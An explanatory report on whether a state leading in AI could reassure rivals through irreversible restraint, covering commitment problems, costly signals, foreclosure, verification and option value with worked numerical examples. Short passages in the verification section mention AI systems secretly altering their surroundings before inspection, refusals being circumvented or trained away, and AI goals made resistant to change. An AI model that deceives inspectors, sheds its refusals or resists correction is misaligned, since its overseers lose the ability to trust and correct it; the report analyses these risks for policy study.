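# Irreversible AI restraint: the tradeoff between being believed and keeping a way back

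## What would a leading AI state have to promise, and why would rivals doubt it?

Irreversible AI restraint is the idea that a state leading in artificial intelligence could reassure its rivals by giving up a threatening capability in a way it cannot easily undo. The idea draws on the history of arms control and the theory of credible commitment, which asks when one party has good reason to believe another's promise. It has gained attention because several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. A state that acquired such systems well before anyone else might be able to overpower other states, whose governments may act on that fear before the systems exist.

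*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a commitment by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI made that easy. The same reasoning applies to any state that leads in AI. In this report, the leader is the state ahead in AI capability, and the rival is the state that must decide whether to believe it. Restraint is any choice by the leader not to build, keep or use an AI capability that threatens others.

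### The commitment problem

War wastes lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer some settlement that avoids the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states still fight and found essentially two answers. The first is that each side may hide how strong or determined it is. The second is that both may see a deal that suits them but fail to make it, because one of them will later have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. This second situation, called a commitment problem, can arise even between governments that understand each other's aims perfectly.

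Suppose a leader and a rival divide 100 units of something valuable in each of ten periods. If they fight now, the war destroys 20 units a period, leaving 35 for the rival and 45 for the leader. Both would do better with a lasting split of 40 for the rival and 60 for the leader. But suppose the leader is about to become much stronger, so that from the second period on it could secure 90 units a period by force. It would then have no reason to leave the rival more than 10.

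War now is worth 350 units to the rival over the ten periods. Peace is worth at most 190, which the rival gets if the leader hands over all 100 units in the first period and 10 in each of the next nine. The leader has nothing more to give in the first period, so to close the gap it would have to promise the rival nearly 28 units in each later period. But by then the leader will be strong enough to refuse.

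Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting from a given date onward, B the value of everything there is to divide, and δ the weight that both put on the next period's payoffs. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. If later periods count as much as the present one, the example gives 810 − 450 = 360 on the left and 1,000 − 800 = 200 on the right. The difference of 160 is the rival's shortfall. A smaller shift would make a deal possible. If the leader could later secure only 70 a period, the rival could count on 30, and peace would be worth up to 370 to the rival.

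Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, so a rival can have this motive without expecting an invasion. An attack made now to stop another state from becoming stronger is called preventive. His example of the motive is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise moderation in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder there whatever it had promised, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon claims only that the preventive motive made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. He also notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, as in AI restraint, because doing so may spare it an attack.

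### What a decisive advantage would take

AI could cause a shift of this size because a lead in it might compound. Systems that help with AI research could speed up the development of their successors, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an early lead could also bring advantages in other technologies. The extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose one's will on all other states and to keep that position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive, and expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents.

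Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such an advantage would require a sudden jump in military power, because other states could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. To do that, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the attacker would have to destroy almost all the missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines of every other nuclear state at once. AI might help by finding the targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry about AI-based intelligence work that locates warheads and submarines, and about autonomous weapons fast enough to disable command posts before an order to retaliate goes out.

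Many analysts doubt that any of this would be enough. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview summary by Rodriguez, the two analysts point out that even if only 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived (25 warheads out of 500), it could do vast damage to the United States. The attacker would also need to be nearly certain of success beforehand, and it cannot test a first strike on the real target. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even after their command networks fail. Fearon also argues, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability.

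Others are less sure. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, thinks it more than 50% likely that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also holds that a large AI lead could make it possible to disarm a nuclear rival. The best practical reason to keep the question open is that deterrent forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to operate the class until late in the century. If AI sped up the science of detection, a submarine could become easy to find decades before its replacement was due. The sceptics seem to have the better argument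 for the near future, but it is much harder to share their confidence over the lifetime of a submarine.

### Why the rival's beliefs matter

A rival may have to act on its beliefs before anyone knows whether a decisive advantage is possible. Its information will probably be poor, because an AI breakthrough is unlikely to leave a trace comparable to that of a nuclear test. Even a nuclear test can be doubted. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first nuclear device, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the result, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

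In the ten-period example, the rival's belief that the leader's strength may jump can be enough to make it prefer war, whether or not the jump is technically possible. Suppose the rival is unsure whether the jump will happen, and expects to keep 40 units in each later period if it doesn't. Even if the leader hands over all 100 units in the first period, the rival prefers war once it puts the chance of the jump above about 41%.

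The rival would do better to accept even the bad peace if fighting would leave it with fewer than 19 units a period. War between nuclear powers could easily be that ruinous, which is the main reason to think a preventive attack unlikely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that intelligence on the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike.

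Yet Rendall and colleagues also recall that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. A rival could also start smaller, with cyberattacks or sabotage, and hope to contain the response. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60% chance that it will take action that sets American AI back by at least six months. These are one analyst's guesses, and the second figure includes covert sabotage well short of war. Patell and Guest note that estimates of preventive conflict differ dramatically between authors.

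For the leader, even a modest chance of war with a nuclear power is worth some effort to reduce. This is easier if the rival already doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the leader would abuse it, because the leader then needs to reassure it only enough that attacking no longer looks better than not attacking. In the example, the leader would have to bring the rival's estimate of the chance of the jump below 41%, not to zero.

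### Three promises

The leading state could promise not to build a capability, not to keep one it already has, or not to use one it keeps. A rival would have to believe something different in each case.

The leader gives up least by promising not to use a capability, because it keeps all its power, but that also makes this promise the hardest to believe. In the example, the leader's strength still jumps, and the rival has only the leader's word that it will keep receiving more than 10. Once the leader had a decisive advantage, other states could no longer punish it for breaking its word. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. Outsiders also cannot tell a leader that would not exploit superiority from an aggressive one that is biding its time. Even a restrained government may lose office to one that is not.

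A promise not to build removes the jump itself, so the rival no longer has to guess at the leader's future intentions. But the rival does need confidence that no secret project exists. Patell and Guest observe that this might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware to rule out hidden data centres. A promise not to keep a capability comes after the leader has built it and knows how to build it again, so the rival has to believe that every copy is gone and that no replacement is under way.

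*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a related distinction between guarantees that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power among major states and guarantees that, even if it does, a state's AI will not threaten the sovereignty of others. Promises not to build or keep a capability support the first kind of guarantee, and promises not to use it support the second.

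### How far the leader can go back

Any of these promises can be easier or harder to reverse. Their irreversibility depends on how long the leader would need to restore what it gave up and how much that would cost. A public statement is easy to reverse, since a president who announces restraint in May can announce the opposite in June. A pause is somewhat harder to reverse. The leader stops training or running certain systems, but it keeps its data centres, engineers and trained models, so work can resume soon after it gives the order. Destroying models, chips or factories is much harder to reverse, because the leader has to replace them before it can start again. The extreme case is foreclosure, which permanently removes an option. A rival that was sure a foreclosure was complete would not have to worry about the leader changing its mind.

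The promise would also have to cover capabilities that the government does not own. In the United States, companies have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI, and Patell and Guest give reasons why a rival would count the companies' systems as the state's. The government can buy what the companies make, and has already awarded military AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also form closer ties with them in future. Even if it kept its distance, a rival might not believe it. Chinese military researchers consistently interpret the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. A pledge that bound the armed forces but not private data centres would therefore reassure few people in Beijing.

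A promise of restraint that is harder to reverse gives a rival more reason to believe it, but it leaves the leader less protected if the rival cheats, a third party races to develop the forbidden capability, or the leader has misjudged the threat.

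## Why does losing the way back make a promise believable?

Giving up an option can make a threat or a promise easier to believe. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls concluding that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can decide whether to do so.

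The army and the driver both bind themselves to look dangerous. A leader that promises restraint wants to look harmless, but Schelling saw that threats depend on promises. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, cites Schelling's example of "stop or I'll shoot", which works only on someone who believes they won't be shot if they stop.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Restrained and aggressive leaders can both say they mean no harm, so states look for costly signals, which are acts that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, for instance by making a public pledge that voters will hold them to. They sink costs when they accept a loss immediately, whatever happens afterwards, as a state does when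 it mobilises troops.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) defines these signals by two properties, when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later. The properties can combine in two other ways, which Quek calls installment costs and reducible costs.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example of a threat | Example of restraint |
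|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | Vowing in public to defend an ally | Vowing in public to respect a rival's sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in the ally's territory | Paying for research on AI that refuses to help attack other states |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Maintaining the base | Committing to fund that research for years |
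| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly | Depositing assets abroad that the state forfeits if it attacks |

Many real signals are of more than one kind. Mobilising troops costs money immediately, improves the state's chances in a war, and can embarrass a government that later backs down.

Experiments suggest that people respond to such costs. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to imagine a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and varied the threat's cost to that country on a scale from 0 to 10. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible for all four kinds of signal, while a cost of 2 helped only when the country could recover it by carrying out the threat. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament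 and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how determined the members judged a country to be.

Both experiments tested threats, however, and Yoder argues that reassurance is harder. A state that intends to fight risks nothing by vowing publicly to do so, because it will never have to back down, and the weapons it buys to show determination will also help it win. A state that wants to reassure others usually has to weaken itself, for example by cutting its forces, which exposes it to third parties even if its intentions are good. Honest states may therefore prefer small gestures, which dishonest states can easily copy.

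### What an aggressive leader can copy

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to AI. In their version, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first chooses how costly a signal to send, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose exploitation is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival would lose 200 from it. Each side would lose 50 in a preventive war. With neither war nor exploitation, both sides get zero.

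Suppose the leader makes a public promise and would lose 30 in reputation by breaking it. An aggressive leader who gains 100 from breaking the promise would still come out 70 ahead. The promise would hold only if the loss were at least 100. Both types of leader would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival could rely on it without knowing which type it faced.

A larger penalty could expose an aggressive leader, but only in the unusual case where the leader prefers war now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. With a penalty of at least 150, it would also prefer war now to making the promise and breaking it. It would therefore refuse to promise, and the rival could tell from the refusal that it was aggressive.

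Reputation is unlikely to be worth 100 when breaking a promise could bring dominance. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. The evidence is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, while Patell and Guest cite one in which the prospect of punishment could make an assurance credible. Foreign governments would have little leverage over a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a leader might prefer prospering among other states to ruling them as a tyrant, but they don't expect this to be enough.

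The leader could try to use the law to make breaking the promise harder. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, which would give opponents a chance to object. The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, the War Powers Consultation Act, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so this definition might not cover it.

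Sunk costs do less to make a promise of restraint believable. If the leader pays 30 before the rival decides, that money is gone whatever the leader does later. An aggressive leader then ends up with 70 if it exploits its advantage and loses 30 if it doesn't, so it still does better by 100 if it exploits.

Raising the price doesn't help either. An aggressive leader that avoids a preventive war saves 50 and keeps its chance to gain another 100, so it would pay up to 150. A restrained leader saves only the 50, so it would pay no more than that. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

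Reducible costs are more promising. If the leader deposits 30 and forfeits it by attacking, an aggressive leader still gains 70 overall, the same as with a public promise. But the leader loses the deposit even if voters don't care about the broken promise and other governments are too weak to punish it. In principle, the leader could raise the deposit to 100, which would cancel the gain from attacking. Patell and Guest warn that a sum large enough to matter may be politically impossible.

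### When the leader becomes stronger, or changes its mind

Even a deposit of 100 may not be enough for long, because AI could strengthen the leader's economy and armed forces so much that exploitation is eventually worth 1,000. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A signal has to keep working after the leader has become far stronger than it was when it sent the signal.

The power shift also makes the leader's present behaviour poor evidence of what it will do later. Yoder gives the example of China, which cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s. American observers knew that even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate while it was relatively weak, and the United States hedged against its rise. With AI the roles may be reversed. Chinese officials would have to predict how the United States would use a decisive advantage by looking at how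 it behaved before it had one.

The leader therefore has to bind itself early. Once it has a decisive advantage, it has little to fear from a preventive attack and so little reason to give anything up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the related argument that agreements to share power after very capable AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before AI sharply accelerates research.

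An early promise has to last a long time, though, and the leader's intentions may change in the meantime. A new government may take office, or the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, because a restrained type of leader can turn into an aggressive one.

In the example, the rival loses 50 by attacking and 200 if the leader exploits its advantage, so it prefers to attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 50/200, or 25%. Suppose the leader has proved that its present government is restrained, but each year there is a 5% chance that an aggressive one will replace it. The chance of that happening within ten years is about 40%. If the rival expected the leader to gain its advantage in ten years, and expected an aggressive government to exploit that advantage, it would attack now, even if it completely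 trusted the present government.

A penalty helps only if it is large enough to restrain every future government. A penalty of 100 would restrain a leader who valued exploitation at 90, but not a successor who valued it at 300. Fearon, quoted by Yoder, argues that tying hands works less well over long periods than in a crisis, because the commitment attaches less directly to the leader who made it. As Patell and Guest point out, regular diplomacy can give the rival fresh evidence about the current leader's aims. But it can provide little evidence about a future government.

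### What foreclosure changes

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure as an alternative to costly signals. A penalty has to outweigh the gain from exploitation and grow if the gain grows, whereas foreclosure removes the gain. In the example, an aggressive leader would get zero instead of 100, and would still get zero if the capability were worth 1,000. The lecture notes *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* similarly distinguish reducing a state's freedom of action, such as by burning bridges, from changing its payoffs, such as by exposing it to public anger.

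An AI leader could foreclose its options in two ways. It could make sure that its systems lack dangerous capabilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. This would probably take deliberate effort, because dangerous skills may emerge as a by-product of general ability. Or it could let its systems have those capabilities but make the systems refuse to use them, even on the government's orders.

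Foreclosure also offers some protection against a change of government. A new president can revoke a predecessor's pledge on the first day in office and dismiss officials known for their moderation, but cannot order an attack with a system that no longer exists. An aggressive government could rebuild the system, so the protection would last only as long as the rebuilding took. If the rival could see that work begin, it would also have a warning that it would not get if the government simply changed its mind.

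### Revealing intentions and limiting harm

An irreversible act might reassure a rival by revealing what the leader wants, or by limiting the harm the leader could do regardless of its intentions. In *International Institutions* (2010), Martin credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. The distinction matters because permanently giving up an option can protect a rival without revealing anything about the leader's intentions.

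In the example, suppose the rival will certainly attack unless the leader gives up the capability. Even an aggressive leader would then give it up, because getting zero is better than losing 50 in a war. The rival would learn nothing about the leader's intentions, but it would be safe from that capability.

If refusing to give up the capability carried only a 10% risk of war, an aggressive leader would refuse. It would have a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 50, which is worth 85 on average. A restrained leader would gain nothing from exploitation, so it would give up the capability to avoid the risk of war, provided that it lost less than 5 by doing so. The rival could then infer that a leader who gave up the capability was restrained. An aggressive leader would keep refusing until the risk of war reached two-thirds, so the rival learns most from a sacrifice made under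 little pressure.

A rival that can be sure of the leader's good intentions is safer in every area, but those intentions may disappear with the next government. A limit on harm covers only what the leader gave up, though it can outlast the government that accepted it. Yoder also warns against inferring too much from cooperation on a single issue, because states have reason to hide which issues matter most to them. Nazi Germany, for instance, presented its aggression in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans rather than the start of a wider expansion. A leader might likewise publicly give up AI cyberweapons because it expected to gain its advantage by finding its rival's submarines.

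### What the rival would have to check

Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it go and knows there is no spare. Leskelä raises a similar worry about AI systems that might redesign themselves so that others could read their intentions. Even after a thorough inspection, others would need considerable resources to confirm that a system had not secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. A government could likewise keep a copy of an AI model that it destroys in front of inspectors.

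If the rival in the example were certain that the leader would exploit any advantage it kept, it would still prefer to attack unless it was at least 75% confident that the foreclosure was real. A leader that had honestly given up the capability could therefore face the same attack as one that had cheated, and would have less to defend itself with.

Patell and Guest doubt that current methods could provide this confidence. Even if the rival could rule out secret projects, it would still struggle to inspect the known systems. The tools for doing so are at an early stage, and the leader would want to limit what inspectors saw, partly to avoid teaching the rival how to build better AI.

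Systems that merely refuse to help with an attack would be especially hard to trust. Users have repeatedly found ways around such refusals, and Patell and Guest consider reliable refusal an unsolved problem. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply remove common forms of refusal training. The leader would therefore have to show that the model refused when inspectors tested it and that nobody had altered it since. A wary rival would much prefer a model that lacks the capability to one that is blocked from using it, although checking that the capability is missing may be just as difficult.

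Permanently giving up an option also fails to make a promise believable if the leader can get the same result another way. Patell and Guest make this point about weapons built to fire only in response to an attack, which would do little to reassure a rival if the rest of the leader's arsenal could still strike first.

Scientific research raises a wider version of the same problem. An AI system that never touched a weapon could help invent a material or sensor that the armed forces later used to overpower the rival, without further help from AI. To prevent this, the leader would have to restrict what its systems contributed to research, and might lose useful discoveries. Patell and Guest think this could be too great a sacrifice. A narrow foreclosure is therefore easier for the leader to accept, but it leaves the rival with more to worry about.

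AI systems can also help to build their successors, which might lack the limits of the originals. Patell and Guest consider a rule by which each system would refuse to help build another unless the new one had the same guarantee. No one knows how to make such behaviour persist over many generations. The rule could also be dangerous, because it is designed to make an AI system's goals harder to change, and developers may need to change them if they turn out to be harmful. Someone could use the same technique to make malicious goals permanent. This is a serious objection even if the technique works, because making the rival safer from the leader would leave everyone less able to correct a mistake.

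### Partial reassurance

These objections are strongest if the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and will want to exploit it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less sure, and even modest doubts can add up.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would gain it if so, and a 70% chance that the leader would then exploit it. The overall chance of exploitation is about 34%, above the 25% at which the rival would attack. If the leader offered a foreclosure that the rival considered only 30% likely to work, the estimate would fall to 24%, just low enough to prevent an attack. The same offer would fall far short with a rival that was certain of exploitation, because it would lower that rival's estimate only to 70%.

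Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures that would each be inadequate alone. A public pledge, closer oversight by Congress and limits on what AI systems can do might together lower the rival's estimate of how likely an advantage is far enough. But a measure could also raise that estimate. Rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might convince the rival that the leader expects to have such weapons soon.

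The rival may also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up in AI or find another source of strength. In that case, the leader would only need to convince the rival that the restraint would be irreversible until then.

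## What does the leader lose when it closes the way back?

A leader that permanently gives up a capability loses the chance to decide later, when it will know more about its rivals and about AI. Economists call the value of that chance "option value". Even a leader with no wish to threaten anyone therefore has a reason to refuse an irreversible promise.

### Why a permanent choice should clear a higher bar

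The idea comes from environmental economics. The owner of a wild valley can build on it this year or wait. Only waiting keeps both choices open, because the valley will not become wild again once it is built on. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an analysis of such decisions in 1974, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* appeared the same year.

Suppose the built-up valley would be worth 60, while the wild valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so an owner who goes by averages builds now. An owner who waits to learn the value will leave the valley wild if it is worth 100 and build if it is worth 0. Waiting is worth 80 on average, 20 more than building now. The owner should build now only if the earlier start brings in at least another 20.

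Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this gain as

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Here θ is whatever the owner does not yet know, B₂(0, θ) is the later benefit of wild land, B₂(1, θ) is the later benefit of built-up land, and E means the average over all possibilities. The left-hand term is the average of the larger benefit in each case, while the right-hand term is the larger of the two average benefits. The difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever new information could change the decision. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the owner in the example cares only about averages. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain benefits with their expected values.

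Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached an equivalent result in a 1994 book about business investment. In their example, a firm must decide whether to build a factory before it knows the future price of the product. They compare the firm's position to holding a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the factory has to earn back the option's value as well as the cost of construction. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the rule that a firm should invest only when waiting would cost more than the information gained is worth.

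Waiting has this value only if there is something to learn. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather information as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay can reduce the benefits of an action or leave it too late to act.

### What the capability would do if things went wrong

If the rival cheats, a leader that has kept its capability can respond before the rival gets far ahead. The leader might use its systems to protect its networks or to help find the rival's secret project. A rival that expects such a response has less to gain by cheating, so the capability can be useful even if the leader never uses it.

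In an essay on restraining AI, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why cheating would be hard to rule out. The United States might be confident that China was building no new data centres, but it could hardly be sure that China had no secret state project improving AI algorithms on hidden chips. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty against it. Carlsmith thinks an agreement may need to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes in case cooperation collapses. A leader with no AI in reserve would depend more on such threats, and carrying them out could start the war it had hoped to avoid.

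A third party, such as a state that never joined the agreement or a private group working in secret, might also attempt a breakout, which is a rush to a forbidden capability before others can respond. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that if only a few states refuse to let others track their AI chips, they might give way to diplomatic pressure, economic pressure or the threat of force. But if such states held enough chips, tracking could become unworkable. Carlsmith calculates that if the leading developer paused, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years at recent rates of progress.

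In a breakout, the leader's reserve might protect the rival too. A rival that had given up the same systems would be just as exposed to the newcomer. It might prefer the leader to keep some means of defence, provided the leader could not also use it to attack.

The leader may also misjudge the rival's aims. A government that seemed cautious when it made the deal could turn out to be much more hostile, without breaking the deal. Carlsmith worries in particular that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, which might then gain permanent military and economic dominance. If the leader had misjudged its rival, it would want its capability back for much the same reasons as if the rival had cheated.

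The technology may also turn out to be less dangerous than the leader feared, or easier to make safe, and a permanent ban would then forgo its benefits. Carlsmith puts an average person's chance of dying in a given year at about 0.75%, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

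Carlsmith expects delay to pass this test for at least a few years, because early safety research should achieve a lot. But delay cannot pass it forever. If the danger started at 20% and fell by one percentage point a year, it would be gone after 20 years, and a permanent ban would keep causing deaths without making anyone safer from AI. Carlsmith thinks never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

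The leader could also come to need the capability it gave up. For example, AI may make biological weapons easier to create, and a government facing an engineered pandemic might want its most capable systems to help design treatments. A leader that had given up only a narrow set of abilities would lose less in such a crisis, because its remaining systems might be good enough.

### A worked example

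The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the rival will cheat, a 7% chance that a third party will break out, and a 6% chance that the leader has misjudged the threat. If these chances are independent, the chance p that at least one occurs is 1 − (0.92 × 0.93 × 0.94), or about 0.20. Suppose also that H, the value of having the capability when something goes wrong, is 100, and that B, the value of the deal to the leader, is 15, perhaps because the deal makes a preventive attack less likely.

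A leader that forecloses gets the deal but loses 100 if it later needs the capability. Compared with keeping the capability and having no deal, foreclosure is worth

B − pH = 15 − 0.20 × 100 = −5

The leader should refuse. If p were only 0.10, foreclosure would be worth +5, and a leader that had to decide today should accept.

But suppose the leader can wait for one period and then foreclose only if nothing has gone wrong. With p at 0.10, it has a 90% chance of getting the deal, and it keeps the capability if it turns out to need it. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which is 8.5 more than foreclosing now. That difference is the option value. It comes from the 10% chance of avoiding a net loss of 85, the capability's value of 100 minus the 15 from the deal.

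If the leader waits, the offer may lapse because the rival loses patience or a new government on either side withdraws. If the chance of this is 63%, waiting is worth about 5, the same as foreclosing now. A leader that thinks the chance is higher should foreclose now.

A leader that can wait also needs a better deal to justify foreclosing immediately. With p at 0.10, a leader that cannot wait should accept any deal worth more than 10. If it can wait, with a 30% chance of losing the offer, the deal must be worth more than about 27. With no risk of losing the offer, the deal must be worth more than 100, the full value of the capability in an emergency.

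These figures overstate the value of waiting because they assume that every problem will appear within one period. The rival could start cheating the year after the leader forecloses. If only half of the danger appeared during the wait, waiting would be worth 9.25, and the leader should foreclose at once if it put the chance of losing the offer above 46%.

The three chances also may not be independent. For example, a breakout by a third party might drive the rival to cheat. If the problems tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is smaller. In the extreme case where the other two happen only when the rival cheats, p falls to 0.08 and foreclosure is worth +7. But the leader could then face several problems at once, and the capability might be worth far more than 100.

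### What the reserve costs

The reserve may provoke the rival to attack or to build its own, though the example has so far treated it as harmless. Barnett points out that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips to keep using AI without supervision. Each stockpile would protect its owner against cheating by others but make the ban harder for everyone to verify.

Someone could also steal the reserve. According to Barnett, a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could therefore skip the hardest part of building the capability, so the leader's reserve could end up causing the kind of breakout it was kept to protect against.

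A reckless government might also misuse the reserve. Officials could turn to a poorly tested system in a crisis, or a later president could use it for the domination that an earlier one had promised to avoid. Carlsmith has a related concern about plans in which one country, even a democracy, uses AI-powered military dominance to enforce restraint on the rest of the world.

Even a small chance of disaster can outweigh the option value. Suppose that holding the reserve during the waiting period could lead to a war, theft or accident in which the leader would lose 200. With p at 0.10, waiting was worth 8.5 more than foreclosing at once, so a 4.25% chance of such a disaster would cancel the advantage. If the chance were 5%, waiting would be worth only 3.5, compared with 5 for foreclosing at once, and the leader would do better to foreclose.

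### When going ahead is irreversible too

Option value can also be an argument for restraint, because creating a dangerous AI system may be as hard for a state to undo as giving one up. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, analyses a similar conflict in pollution policy. If a government makes power stations install expensive filters, nobody gets the money back if the pollution turns out to do little harm. The government therefore has a reason to wait, but it also has a reason to act early, because the pollution may do lasting damage in the meantime.

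In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and stops a pollutant that does either $10 or $30 of damage per ton each year. In ten years, the government will learn which figure is right. If 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year, waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1% disappears, so that the damage lasts longer, acting at once is better by $162 million. The government is equally uncertain about the harm in both cases, but a modest change in how long the damage lasts reverses which choice is better.

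Greater uncertainty about the harm can strengthen the case for waiting. When Pindyck changes the possible damage to $0 or $40, keeping the average the same, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. The value of waiting comes only from the case in which the government would regret having spent the money. Likewise, in the AI example, the option value comes only from the cases in which the leader would regret having closed the way back.

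In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider a government that may act too late. Some polluted lakes recover only slowly, and in others the trout never return because another species has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if a government that fails to act then expects that acting later could never be worthwhile. The prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting in a critical period, because the information would otherwise arrive too late to use. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, that prospect could strengthen or weaken the case for acting, since the government may still learn something in time to use it.

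A government sometimes learns about a danger by letting it continue, which weakens the case for early control. The same is true of AI. Developers learn how advanced systems behave partly by building them, so a leader that stopped early might never find out whether stopping was necessary.

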